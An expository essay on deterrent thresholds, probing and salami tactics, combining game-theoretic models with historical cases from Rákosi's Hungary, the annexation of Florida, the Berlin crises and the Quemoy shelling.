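# Probing and Salami Tactics against Untested Deterrent Thresholds

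## What a deterrent threshold is and how it can be tested

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an act by threatening a response that would make the act not worth committing. States use it to protect their borders and allies, and parents, landlords and neighbours use it on a smaller scale. The defender is the party that makes the threat, and the challenger is the party that commits or considers the act. *Deterrence and Compellence*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, San Diego, separates deterrence, which persuades an opponent not to start something, from compellence, which persuades an opponent to stop or change what it is already doing. Compellence has a deadline, while deterrence can require the defender to wait for decades, and no event occurs if the threat works.

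A deterrent threshold is the size or number of violations at which a defender carries out its threatened response. Few defenders would carry out their threat over every violation. A state that promises war in answer to an invasion will not go to war over one soldier who strays across the border, so its threshold lies somewhere between the two. A challenger can look for the threshold by probing, which means committing limited violations and watching what the defender does. It can also use salami tactics, a series of gains that are each too small to draw the threatened response but add up to a large gain.

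A dispute over a garden fence shows what a deterrent threshold is and how it can be tested. A woman tells her neighbour that she will take him to court if he ever moves the fence between their gardens. He moves it anyway, four centimetres a year, always while repainting it or replacing a rotten post. She never sues, because no single year's shift is worth a lawyer's fee to her, and after fifteen years he has gained a strip sixty centimetres wide.

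### Stated, actual and believed thresholds

Her announcement set a stated threshold, or red line, that she would sue over any movement of the fence. Suppose that she would actually sue only over a shift of twenty centimetres or more in one year, and would grumble about anything less but let it go. Twenty centimetres is then her actual threshold, and it determines whether he ends up in court. His behaviour, however, depends on what he believes she would do, and he believes that she would sue at five centimetres.

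A nation's stated threshold can differ from its actual one in more than one way. In "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist and strategist Thomas Schelling observes that nations bluff, and that they also make threats in earnest and then change their minds when the moment arrives, because many territories are not worth a war. The second case makes a threshold harder to measure. A bluffer at least knows where she would stop, but a sincere defender may be wrong about her actual threshold, since it concerns what she would do in a situation that has not yet come about.

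People may also doubt a commitment that is real. Nobody doubts that American troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. The United States hardly needs to tell an enemy that it will fight if attacked, but it goes to great lengths to explain that it will fight for others. *The Art of Commitment* says that "saying so, unfortunately, does not make it true," and adds that people do not always believe a true statement. The first point concerns the gap between stated and actual thresholds, and the second concerns the gap between actual and believed ones.

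Some parties have no stated threshold, or respond at a point they never chose. The point at which such a party begins to respond is its implicit threshold. An implicit threshold can come from habit or, in an AI agent, from training.

### Why successful deterrence leaves the threshold unobserved

As the San Diego notes put it, it is "hard to know if success is due to deterrence", because the challenger may never have wanted to act. Even when the threat alone stopped the challenger, a long peace gives almost no information about the threshold, and a small repeated game shows why.

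Two players, a defender and a challenger, meet once a year, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each earns 3. A player who defects alone earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. If both defect, each earns 1. The defender plays a trigger strategy, in which she cooperates until the challenger defects and then punishes him by defecting every year. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the challenger gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. Permanent cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − δ) to him. Defecting earns him 5 at once and 1 in every later year, for a total value of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good as defection whenever δ is 1/2 or more, so a moderately patient challenger never defects and the defender never punishes.

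Her punishment is off-path behaviour, meaning something a player would do in a situation that never arises in normal play. The arrangement depends on this punishment, even though nobody sees it.

Suppose instead that the defender would cooperate whatever happened. She cooperates every year because she expects the challenger to retaliate if she does not, and she has no intention of punishing anyone. The challenger still believes that he faces a trigger strategy, so he keeps cooperating too, and every year he observes exactly what he expected. His best response, the strategy that would earn him the most against this defender, is to defect every year and collect 5 instead of 3. He will not discover this, because he could learn it only by defecting, and he believes that she would punish him if he did.

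Game theorists call such a situation a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. Play is stable and each player's beliefs fit everything that has happened, but those beliefs may be wrong about what would follow from actions no one has tried. The more familiar Nash equilibrium is stricter, because each player's strategy must be a best response to what the other would actually do, including after a deviation. The challenger who cooperates with a harmless defender does not meet this condition.

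The same reasoning applies to violations that vary in size. The neighbour believes that the threshold is five centimetres a year, when it is actually twenty, so he takes four. She does nothing, as he predicted, but she would do nothing at four under either threshold, so her inaction doesn't reveal his mistake. He could have taken nineteen centimetres a year, so she keeps fifteen that she would otherwise have lost.

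A challenger who overestimates the threshold soon discovers his mistake. If he had put the threshold at thirty and moved the fence by twenty-five, he would have received a summons within the month. Ordinary play therefore corrects challengers who think the defender more lenient than she is, but not those who think her stricter. If she notices every shift and her threshold stays the same, the largest violation she has tolerated is a lower bound on that threshold. For a line that no one has ever tested, the lower bound is zero. A defender can therefore keep a reputation for strictness for a long time even if she would not live up to it, but she is vulnerable, because a challenger who suspects this has a good reason to try a test that risks little.

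### Probes, slices and faits accomplis

A probe is that experiment, a limited violation that the challenger makes mainly to learn how the defender responds. A salami slice is a limited violation that he makes for the gain. The two aims can conflict, because the defender has to notice a probe for the challenger to learn anything from her silence, whereas a slice is safest when no one sees it. If the neighbour hammers a surveyor's peg into her lawn, waits a day to see whether she complains and then pulls it out, he has probed without gaining any land. If he shifts a post while she is abroad, he gains four centimetres but doesn't find out how she would respond.

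Most real cases fall between these extremes. He moves the post while she is watering her roses, keeps the ground and notes that she said good morning. *Salami Tactics*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, similarly argues that even a failed slice can give a state valuable intelligence about its rival's interests and willingness to compete. The article also quotes Schelling's advice to limit the damage from failure by probing a commitment in a noncommittal way, "pretending the trespass was inadvertent or unauthorized if one meets resistance". This is deniability, the ability to present a violation as an accident or as someone else's act.

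North Korea's limited violence against the alliance of the United States and South Korea is an international example of using the same act to measure a threshold and try to shift it. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, describes this violence as a recurring, deliberate probe that Pyongyang calibrates to stay clear of the alliance's red lines. He says it also aims to erode the alliance's credibility, which would be a gain in itself.

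A slice usually takes the form of a fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact"), a change made without the defender's consent that leaves the defender to accept the result or start a confrontation. *Salami Tactics* stresses that this shifts the risk of disturbing the peace from the challenger to the defender, who will appear to have caused any quarrel that follows. The article cites a finding by the political scientist Dan Altman that, since the First World War, states have taken territory by fait accompli about nine times for every time they have won it through a coercive threat.

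But a fait accompli need not be small or part of a series. Jackson classifies faits accomplis as gradual or decisive, and as coercive or non-coercive. His example of a decisive, non-coercive one is the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in a single step in 1956. Salami tactics are the gradual variety. The paper *Salami Tactics* defines them as requiring a lasting rivalry, a fait accompli, a scope limited enough that the challenger expects no major retaliation, and the prospect of repetition. The term describes a policy, not an outcome, so a challenger whom the defender stops at the first slice was still using salami tactics if he meant to take more.

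"Gray zone" is a looser term for hostile action between ordinary competition and open war, often of a kind that is hard to attribute or classify. Challengers probe, slice and present faits accomplis in this setting. *Salami Tactics* reports frequent criticism that the category is too broad to yield precise advice. The criticism seems fair, because the label identifies an act as hostile and short of war but leaves open whether the challenger wanted information, ground or both.

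### From Rákosi's Hungary to *Arms and Influence*

The term "salami tactics" comes from Budapest. In the Hungarian election of November 1945, the Smallholders' Party won an absolute majority and the Communists won 17 per cent of the vote. Two and a half years later, the Communists had absorbed or broken every serious rival. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, explained the method to a party school on 29 February 1952, in a lecture published in English as Rákosi (1952), *How we took over Hungary*.

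In March 1946 a bloc of left-wing parties and trade unions brought Budapest's workers onto the streets and demanded that the Smallholders purge themselves of "reactionaries". The Smallholders expelled 21 of their own deputies. More expulsions followed, of single members or small groups, and by mid-1947 the party's secretary-general was under arrest and its prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, had resigned while in Switzerland. This slicing was called "salami tactics". Rákosi explained that the Communists "measured possible reactions carefully" before making any demand, which served as a probe. They began with modest claims so that their opponents would not join forces, then demanded more. They took over the economy in slices too. They asked for state control of the banks and later for the nationalisation of the largest ones; they took the mines, then the big machine factories and the foundries. The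 state took over industry in four or five phases over several years.

The Communists made one exception, insisting on full control of the State Security Authority from the first day. Time magazine, reporting the lecture in 1952, remarked that here Rákosi had wanted the whole sausage at the start. The choice was shrewd because the party that controlled the political police had much influence over who could resist the later slices.

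His account is limited evidence that small steps work by themselves, because Soviet troops occupied the country throughout. When parliament refused to lift the immunity of the Smallholders' secretary-general, the Soviet authorities arrested him. The Smallholders did give way slice by slice, but nobody can say how far the slicing would have gone without the occupation.

It is also uncertain whether Rákosi invented the phrase. In the English translation, he says "we called" the work salami tactics, but the verb in the Hungarian text, Rákosi (1952), *Népi demokráciánk útja*, is *nevezték akkor*, "they called it at the time", which suggests he was repeating an expression already in use. The historian Norman Stone suggested that the phrase may have come from Zoltán Pfeiffer, an opponent whose party the Communists dissolved. The image is older than the lecture. Popik, in an entry also titled *Salami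 Tactics*, reproduces quotations from the Oxford English Dictionary, and the earliest, from June 1947, reports people in Budapest saying "Rakosi has eaten the last of the salami". The full phrase first appears in Popik's English examples in 1952, when newspapers reported the lecture.

Schelling gave "salami tactics" the meaning that students of deterrence now use. In Hungary the salami was a political party, and the victims, under pressure, did much of the cutting themselves. In *Arms and Influence* the salami is whatever a deterrent threat protects, and the slices are thin so that none of them will trigger the threat. Schelling jokes that a child must have invented the tactic. Told by his parents not to go into the water, the child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If they allow that, he stands up and then wades deeper little by little, never doing anything clearly worse than what they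 allowed a minute earlier, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

The parents lose more than a few metres of water. In a passage that Jackson quotes, Schelling says that such steps do not quite invoke the defender's commitment but make it "appear porous and infirm". Each step the parents tolerate raises the threshold that the child believes in. It may also raise the threshold at which they would act, because it is hard to punish him for wading in to his knees when they have just let him wade in to his ankles.

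## Why a defender lets small violations pass

The parents let the child wade because no single step is worth the trouble of hauling him out. *Salami Tactics*, a 2021 paper by the political scientist Richard Maass, presents a formal model of this kind of choice. The challenger first decides whether to present a fait accompli. If he does, the defender decides whether to accept it or retaliate.

### The two decisions

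If the challenger does nothing, each side keeps the value it places on the status quo, Q. By carrying out a fait accompli, the challenger loses c but takes influence worth i from the defender. Later slices may follow, from which the challenger expects further gains g and the defender expects further losses x. (Maass writes both as x, with different subscripts.) The two amounts can differ because the defender does not know the challenger's plans.

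If the defender retaliates, she loses r and inflicts a punishment worth u on the challenger. With probability v, her retaliation reverses the fait accompli, and she recovers the slice and avoids the further losses. If it fails, she loses r in addition to what she would have lost by accepting.

| Outcome | Challenger's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No fait accompli | Q | Q |
| The defender accepts | Q − c + i + g | Q − i − x |
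| The defender retaliates | Q − c − u + (1 − v)(i + g) | Q − r − (1 − v)(i + x) |

Comparing the defender's last two payoffs shows that she does better by accepting whenever

r > v(i + x).

A defender accepts a small violation when the harm to her from retaliating would exceed the present and future losses it might prevent, multiplied by its chance of preventing them. She may accept it even if she values the territory, sees exactly what the challenger is doing and is sure of winning.

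A challenger who is certain that she will accept needs only i + g > c. If he is uncertain, let p be the probability that she accepts. He should then act when

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + g) > c + (1 − p)u.

The left side is his expected gain, allowing for the chance that she retaliates and succeeds. The right side is the cost of the fait accompli plus the punishment he expects.

The defender's inequality also gives a formula for her deterrent threshold. She accepts any slice for which i is less than r/v − x, so her threshold is high when retaliation would hurt her badly or is unlikely to work, and it falls as she grows more afraid of what will follow. The challenger takes a slice only if i is more than c − g. Maass combines the two conditions into r > v(c + x − g), which is the condition for there to be a slice large enough for the challenger to want and small enough for the defender to accept. A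 challenger who expects a great deal from later slices may even take a first one that is worth less than what he loses by taking it.

Maass cautions that all these quantities are the challenger's estimates, including the defender's fear, so r/v − x is the threshold the challenger believes in. If the defender values the stakes differently than he estimates, her actual threshold differs too, and she may surprise him.

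A challenger may also go ahead when he expects retaliation, if (1 − v)(i + g) > c + u. Maass uses this case to explain why Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 although it probably expected sanctions. The explanation is less satisfactory for the defender, who in the model gains from retaliating only if she reverses the fait accompli. The punishment u hurts the challenger but doesn't help her. A government that imposes costly sanctions with little hope of recovering the territory must therefore have another aim, such as discouraging the next attempt.

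### Five conditions and the annexation of Florida

Maass derives five conditions that make salami tactics attractive:

- retaliation would cost the defender a great deal (high r);
- she would be unlikely to reverse the fait accompli (low v);
- the fait accompli is cheap to carry out (low c);
- she has little fear of further losses (low x);
- the challenger expects further gains (high g).

The challenger can influence several of these conditions. He can fortify what he has taken, threaten to answer any retaliation and insist that he wants nothing more. The last two conditions are in tension, since he does best when he has large ambitions but the defender thinks he has none.

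His main historical case is the American annexation of Florida. When James Madison became president in 1809, Spain held Florida with a few poorly defended forts. Madison sent an agent to encourage a revolt in West Florida. Rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge in September 1810, and Madison annexed the district a month later. In 1812 another of his agents gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized a border town and Amelia Island, further east. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with more than 1,000 men, under orders to deal with the Seminoles, and took every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. Spain ceded the territory the following year.

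Most of the faits accomplis required only a few agents, local rebels and militia. Retaliation would have been ruinous for Spain. Its American colonies were in revolt, the European powers had agreed to deny it military aid, and in December 1818 the secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, threatened to recognise the new Latin American republics. Reversal was also unlikely once Jackson held the forts. Adams warned the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, that without an early agreement Spain would have no Florida left to give.

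American leaders tried to limit Spain's fears. Madison disowned the agent behind the "Patriots" when Britain protested, but told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots hand the land back. His successor, James Monroe, rebuked Jackson strongly enough to convince Onís that the general had acted on his own. The United States also offered Spain a firm boundary with Mexico and, in the 1819 treaty, renounced any claim to Texas. Six years later Adams told his envoy in Mexico to ask about moving that boundary, and later presidents annexed everything from Texas to California.

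All five conditions are present, but Maass chose the case because it fitted the model's assumptions, and he leaves cases in which states did not use salami tactics to later research. Spain was also so weak that the governor of West Florida offered in 1810 to hand over his province if help did not arrive, so we can learn little from the case about how a stronger defender would have behaved. Opposition within the United States, as well as Spain's response, kept the slices small. The Senate narrowly defeated a proposal to seize the whole of Florida during the War of 1812.

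### Ten slices

The outcome can depend heavily on x, the defender's fear of further losses. Suppose she is protecting ten slices worth 10 each, and retaliation costs her 35 and always succeeds. It ends the challenger's campaign and recovers the latest slice, but not the earlier ones. If she judges each slice by itself, she will never retaliate, because 35 is more than the 10 she would recover, and she will lose all 100.

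Now let q be the probability she assigns to the challenger's taking everything rather than stopping at the current slice. At slice k there are 10 − k slices still to come, so her expected future loss is 10q(10 − k). She should fight when 10 + 10q(10 − k) is at least 35, which means when

q ≥ 2.5/(10 − k).

The table compares this requirement with the suspicions of two defenders, Anna and Beth. Both initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the challenger wants everything. Anna's estimate rises by 5 percentage points with each slice, and Beth's by 10.

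| Slice | Value still at stake | q needed to fight | Anna's q | Beth's q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 28% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 90 | 31% | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 80 | 36% | 30% | 40% (fights) |
| 4 | 70 | 42% | 35% | |
| 5 | 60 | 50% | 40% | |
| 6 | 50 | 63% | 45% | |
| 7 | 40 | 83% | 50% | |
| 8 | 30 | never | 55% | |

Beth accepts two slices and fights over the third, so she loses 20 in slices and 35 in the fight. Anna never fights and loses 100. From the eighth slice onwards, Anna would be right to give way even if she were certain of the challenger's plans, because she would lose 35 by fighting and only 30 by giving way. The defender needs stronger suspicion to justify a fight as the stake shrinks, and the challenger succeeds if her suspicion rises too slowly to reach that level. He runs his greatest risk at the beginning, when she has the most to lose but the least evidence against him.

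### Conceding in order to learn

The calculation above compares fighting now with never fighting, but a defender can also wait to see whether the challenger takes another slice. Suppose q is 50 per cent at the first slice, well above the 28 per cent in the table. If she fights at once, she loses 35. If she waits, she loses 10, and half the time the challenger stops there. The other half of the time he takes a second slice, which shows that he wants everything, and she fights then. Her expected loss from waiting is 10 + 0.5 × 35, or 27.5, so waiting is better. It remains better until q reaches about 71 per cent.

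Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, studied a harder version of this decision, modelled on Britain's position in the 1930s. A declining state does not know whether a rising state has limited or unlimited aims. It would rather concede than fight if the aims are limited, but if they are unlimited it would rather fight, and the sooner the better, because it is growing weaker. If it stands firm early, it will be stronger in any war that follows but more likely to fight a war it could have avoided. Powell found that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions, and does so for sound reasons, even though this is the response a salami-slicing challenger wants.

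A defender who is growing weaker has less time to make up her mind. If the cost of fighting in the ten-slice example starts at 35 and rises by 5 with each slice, she needs to be 90 per cent sure by the fifth slice that the challenger will take all the rest. At the sixth, fighting would cost 60 and save at most 50.

*When to Appease and When to Punish*, a working paper by Levine and Ohanian (2024), gives another reason to wait. In its model, a small attack may precede a larger one, and some challengers will make the small attack whatever the defender threatens. Some of those challengers then leave voluntarily. A defender who punishes the small attack bears the burden of punishing all of them, while one who waits bears it only for those who stay. If she has committed firmly enough to punishing the larger attack, the other challengers do not make even the small one. The paper's example of a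 challenger who stopped is Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974, met a negligible response and launched no larger attack in the next 49 years.

For other costs and probabilities, Levine and Ohanian find an equilibrium in which a strong defender punishes the small attack to show her strength, while a weak one lets it pass and suffers the larger attack. Either a strong or a weak defender can therefore tolerate a small violation, so a challenger who sees her do so cannot infer her strength unless he also knows which of these situations he is in.

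A defender may concede slice by slice even when she has nothing to learn by waiting. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide territory year after year. The challenger chooses the division, and the defender accepts it or starts a war that eliminates the loser. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held the year before, so every concession lowers the defender's chance of winning a later war. The challenger takes just enough to make her indifferent between fighting now and enjoying what is left for a year before fighting with worse odds.

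In a simple case, each side values territory in proportion to its size, and its chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. Let C be the defender's cost of war, measured so that holding all the territory for one year is worth 1, and let δ again be the weight on next year's payoff. Fearon's equation gives the challenger C(1 − δ)² each year. If C is 1 and δ is 0.9, he takes 1 per cent of the territory each year. A defender who begins with half of it has nothing after fifty years, and she would not have done better by fighting in any of those years.

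This defender differs from one in the ten-slice example who is certain of the worst and fights over the first slice. In that example the slices have a fixed size and she can ensure success for 35, whereas Fearon's challenger trims each slice to what the defender will tolerate. The slicing need not eliminate her, either. Fearon finds that the two states settle on a stable division when extra territory has little effect on the odds of winning. War can break out if the challenger cannot cut thinly enough, for example because the next piece of land lies across a river and would give him a sudden military advantage.

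### When a small violation reveals large aims

Salami tactics depend on the defender learning little from each slice. *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence* (Gurantz and Hirsch 2017) shows that the defender may instead learn a great deal from the first one. In its model, a defender tries to deter a violation that has both intrinsic and military value, and she fears what the challenger may do later. Under some conditions, even a very minor violation tests whether the challenger is belligerent. The defender's threat of war is then credible, even though the violation is trivial and she initially thought the challenger was probably harmless.

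In the ten-slice example, suppose the defender thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the challenger wants everything, and both sides expect her to fight over the first slice. A challenger with modest aims will leave it alone, because he would face retaliation over something worth 10. Only a challenger who wants everything and is ready for a fight would take it. If the challenger takes the slice, her estimate of q therefore jumps from 5 per cent to nearly 100. She now expects to lose almost everything unless she acts, so she accepts a loss of 35 to fight. Fear can thus benefit a defender by making her threat credible.

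But the opposite expectation can also sustain itself. If both sides expect her to let the first slice pass, both modest and ambitious challengers will take it. She then learns nothing from seeing it taken, so q stays at 5 per cent and she lets it pass, as expected.

An untested threshold makes the first outcome harder to reach. A challenger with modest aims who doubts the threat may take a slice just to see what happens, so a defender who knows this cannot treat the slice as proof of large ambitions. Deniability also weakens the test, because the defender learns little about a government's aims from a patrol that might have crossed the line by mistake. Gurantz and Hirsch's argument gives a defender good reason to make her threat over small violations clear before the first one occurs, but it helps her much less after she has tolerated several.

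### Does backing down damage a reputation?

The defender may also fight over a slice to build a reputation with other challengers, or with the same challenger in a later dispute. If that reputation is worth b, she fights when r − b is less than v(i + x). If b is 10 in the ten-slice example, the suspicion she needs to fight over the first slice falls from 28 to 17 per cent, and she may have reason to fight as late as the eighth. If b is 30, she should fight over every slice, even if she is sure that the challenger will stop. Whether it is rational to tolerate small violations therefore depends heavily on the value of reputation, which scholars have disputed for decades.

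American officials during the Cold War placed great value on their country's reputation. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) cites a 1965 Defense Department memo that attributed 70 per cent of the justification for staying in Vietnam to protecting that reputation. According to a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, the importance of reputation was so intuitive that Cold War discussions tended to accept it somewhat uncritically.

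According to the same commentary, the political scientist Jonathan Mercer attacked the idea after the Cold War by pointing to cognitive biases in how people form reputations. Other sceptics studied leaders who faced several crises, including Hitler in the 1930s, and found that they discussed their opponents' past behaviour less than their opponents' capabilities and resolve. If leaders ignore past behaviour, a defender gains nothing by fighting to improve its record.

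Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had already rejected this conclusion in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), and in *What American Credibility Myth?* they argue that the sceptics' method was biased against finding reputation effects. The objection has force, because a leader who calls an opponent resolute may be relying on what that opponent did last time, even if he doesn't mention it. In their own statistical work, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo examine whether a state's reputation for resolve affects how likely it is to become involved in later disputes.

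A sceptic whom they had criticised replied in the online magazine War on the Rocks, questioning whether their tests measured reputation at all. The sceptic also cited Saddam Hussein, who faced a United States that had carried out all its past compellent threats in crises. Saddam believed the Americans would act, but he resisted anyway. The example shows that a credible threat can fail, but it is weak evidence that records do not matter, because the American record may have helped make the threat credible. It also concerns compellence rather than deterrence, so it may not apply to a challenger who only has to refrain from taking a slice.

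Opinion has since moved towards the view that reputations exist. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports growing agreement that they attach to both states and leaders. But fighting may not improve them. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, finds that backing down damages a state's reputation for resolve, other things being equal, but that a state that fights can lose as much or more if it shows signs of war-weariness. This means b could be zero or negative.

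The challenger can also influence how much a defender loses by giving way. In an experiment, *Untying Hands* (2021) found that counterthreats, reassurance and appeals to norms could each reduce the reputational damage that people saw in backing down. Madison and Monroe used some of the same methods on Spain when they spoke of self-defence and offered a firm boundary.

Treisman (2004) argues that the usual presumption against appeasement is far too strong. A defender with limited resources who concedes to one challenger has more left to resist others, and those others need not conclude that she lacks resolve. His example is late nineteenth-century Britain, which was challenged first by the United States and later by France. The argument is weaker against salami tactics, because the same challenger returns after each concession, and the defender must use the resources she saved against an opponent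 whom her concession has strengthened.

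## How adversaries used gaps in stated lines during the Cold War

The great powers of the Cold War could fight, unlike Spain, which had given up Florida piece by piece because it was too weak. But they dreaded the consequences of war, so each looked for gains that the other side's threats did not quite cover.

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, built a theory of crises around the search for gaps in stated lines. The challenger tries to take what he wants by fait accompli, while the defender sets red lines to stop him. Each side takes as much as it can without openly firing on the other. This differs from the established view that states prevail by signalling resolve, often through brinkmanship, as ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, summarises it in a notice of Altman's later article "Advancing without Attacking". Altman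 argues that a red line is especially vulnerable if it has any of four weaknesses, which he describes as types of gray area.

The Cold War lines described below had four kinds of gap, which the garden fence can illustrate. A line is arbitrary if nothing distinguishes it from the points on either side. If the woman lets her neighbour take twenty centimetres, she will struggle to explain why she is suing over twenty-one. A line is imprecise if the two sides can disagree about where it runs, as they would if she forbade any "serious" encroachment. It is incomplete if it leaves out another way of doing the same harm, as when she forbids him to move the fence and he builds a shed on her side of it. It is unverifiable if she cannot tell whether he has crossed it, perhaps because nobody surveyed the boundary.

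### The Berlin blockade

After the Second World War, American, British and French troops occupied the western sectors of Berlin, about 100 miles inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Western powers had a written agreement with the Soviet Union for three air corridors into the city, each 20 miles wide, but only verbal understandings for roads, railways and canals. An attack on their garrisons would probably have meant war, but they had not said how they would respond if the Soviets blocked the ground and water routes.

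At the start of April 1948, Soviet officials probed the Western position in Berlin by demanding to inspect Western military trains. The Americans refused and briefly supplied their garrison by air. On 24 June, after the Western powers had introduced a new currency in their sectors of the city, the Soviet authorities cut off all surface traffic to those sectors, citing technical difficulties on the railway. The more than two million people living there had enough food for about five weeks.

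General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted to send an armed convoy up the motorway to Berlin. Washington refused because the convoy would have had to open fire or turn back if Soviet troops blocked its way. An airlift left the Soviets with the decision to use force, since they could stop the transport aircraft only by shooting them down. Jackson quotes the political scientist Oran Young's description of the fait accompli as "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate", which fits both the blockade and the airlift.

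Soviet fighters harassed the transports supplying West Berlin but did not open fire. By April 1949 the airlift was delivering nearly 8,000 tons a day, more than the roughly 5,000 that planners had thought the city needed, and on 12 May the Soviet Union lifted the blockade. Soviet leaders had learned that the Western powers would go to great expense to stay, and the Western powers had learned that the Soviet Union would not shoot at aircraft in the air corridors. Neither side had learned how the United States would respond to an attack on the city.

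The Berlin blockade, one of Altman's two case studies, supports his view that crises are partly contests of ingenuity. But resolve also mattered. The transport planes were safe only because Soviet leaders thought that shooting them down might start a war, and President Truman encouraged that belief by moving B-29 bombers to Britain in July 1948.

According to *Deterrence in American foreign policy* (George and Smoke, 1974), there was no major crisis over Berlin for almost ten years afterwards. Then in November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to leave, after which he would give East Germany control of the access routes. In practice, East German guards would stamp the papers instead of Soviet ones, a change hardly anyone would go to war over. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, suggested that the West might treat the East Germans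 as Soviet agents, which came close to conceding that change in advance. The larger demand for Western withdrawal failed, and Khrushchev let his deadline pass in May 1959 with Western troops still in the city, though by then he had obtained a conference of foreign ministers.

### The Wall and Checkpoint Charlie

Khrushchev renewed his demand in June 1961. On 25 July President Kennedy replied in a televised speech that the United States would not let the Communists drive it out of Berlin, either gradually or by force. He pledged to defend the presence of Western troops in West Berlin, their access to it and the freedom of its people. He also asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for defence. But he promised nothing about movement between the two halves of the city, although the four occupying powers still claimed rights in the whole of it. Five days later Senator William Fulbright, chairman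 of the Foreign Relations Committee, said on television that he did not understand why the East Germans had not closed their border.

East Germany had good reason to close the border in Berlin. About 30,000 people had fled the country in July 1961 alone, many by crossing into West Berlin. Early on 13 August, East German police and militia strung barbed wire along their own side of the boundary. They did not touch the Western garrisons or the access routes, and Soviet troops stayed back. When nobody intervened, builders began to replace the wire with concrete.

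Kennedy's stated line was clear enough but incomplete, and the Wall went up in the part he had left out. Enforcing a wider line would have been difficult. If Western soldiers had pulled down the wire, the East Germans could have put it up again one street further back, and the soldiers would have had to invade East Berlin to stop them. Kennedy told an aide that a wall was much better than a war. He also took it as a sign that Khrushchev's aims were limited, since Khrushchev would hardly need a wall if he meant to seize the whole city. To reassure West Berliners, Kennedy sent 1,500 more soldiers up the motorway, which also tested whether the route was still open.

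East Germany then took smaller steps. On 22 August it restricted foreigners, including Allied personnel, to a single crossing point, which the Americans called Checkpoint Charlie, and warned people to keep 100 metres away from the boundary on both sides. The Western powers put up with the crossing restriction, which affected East Berlin. But with the warning East Germany was claiming the right to give orders in West Berlin, and the next day the Western powers sent about 1,000 troops, with tanks, to patrol right up to the boundary. East Germany did not enforce the 100-metre limit on the western side.

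The standoff at Checkpoint Charlie began with an imprecise line. Allied officials had a right to enter East Berlin, but the Allies did not agree on what checks to accept. British officials in civilian clothes showed their papers to East German guards, while the Americans refused to show theirs to anyone but a Soviet officer. On 22 October the guards stopped Allan Lightner, a senior American diplomat on his way to the opera, and asked for his passport. Clay, whom Kennedy had sent back to Berlin, had American soldiers escort him through. After several more armed escorts, American tanks moved up to the crossing. Soviet tanks faced them from 27 October until the following morning. The two governments then arranged through private contacts for both sides to withdraw their tanks a few metres at a time, with a Soviet tank moving first.

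This time the Americans were probing. Clay wanted to prove that the Soviet Union, not East Germany, was in charge of East Berlin, and the arrival of Soviet tanks proved it. Their arrival also showed that Moscow would defend the Wall, which ended the escorts. West Berlin remained in Western hands for the rest of the Cold War. In 1971 the four powers closed the gap that Stalin had used in 1948 by agreeing in writing that civilian traffic to the city by road, rail and water would be unimpeded.

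### Quemoy and Matsu

After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held Taiwan and several groups of small islands just off the mainland. The best known are Quemoy and Matsu, now usually spelled Kinmen and Mazu. Quemoy lies within artillery range of the port of Xiamen and more than 100 miles from Taiwan.

Mao Zedong's forces began to shell Quemoy heavily in September 1954. In December the United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores. The treaty did not name Quemoy or the other offshore islands, but allowed the two governments to add territories by agreement. This drew a line through the sea around Taiwan and left it unclear whether the United States would defend the islands beyond it. In January 1955 Mao's troops stormed Yijiangshan, a small island near the Dachens, some 200 miles north of Taiwan. President Eisenhower decided that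 the Dachens were not worth defending, and the American navy helped the Nationalists evacuate them.

After giving up one group of islands, Washington had no obvious principle for holding the next. Congress passed a resolution that allowed the president to protect Taiwan, the Pescadores and "related positions and territories", and left him to decide which those were. Eisenhower wanted the ambiguity. If he promised to defend Quemoy, he might have to fight a large war for a very small island, and Chiang might provoke one. If he ruled out defending it, he would be giving it away. When his press secretary worried about questions on the subject, Eisenhower said he would just confuse the reporters. At the same time, he and Dulles spoke publicly about using tactical nuclear weapons. In April 1955 China offered to negotiate, and its shelling soon died down.

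Mao had learned that the Americans would not defend every Nationalist-held island, but he did not know which ones they would defend. On 23 August 1958 his forces began shelling Quemoy again, partly to see how far the Americans would go to defend it. The bombardment threatened to starve the garrison, which by then included a large part of Chiang's army. China also claimed territorial waters extending twelve miles from its coast. The United States refused to recognise the claim and escorted Nationalist supply ships to within three miles of Quemoy. Mao ordered his gunners to fire on the Nationalist ships but not the American ones.

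China's twelve-mile line thus turned out to be a bluff against the American navy. The Americans, in turn, stayed out of the last three miles and did not attack the mainland batteries. The crisis eased once supplies were getting through. In late October China announced that it would shell the islands only on odd-numbered days, and it continued to do so, later with propaganda leaflets, until the end of 1978.

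Mao came to think that Nationalist troops on Quemoy and Matsu, so near the coast, helped tie Taiwan to China, and that he was better off leaving them there. His restraint may have owed as much to this as to fear of the United States. Taiwan still governs both, but that may not show that deliberate American vagueness worked.

### Offensive weapons in Cuba

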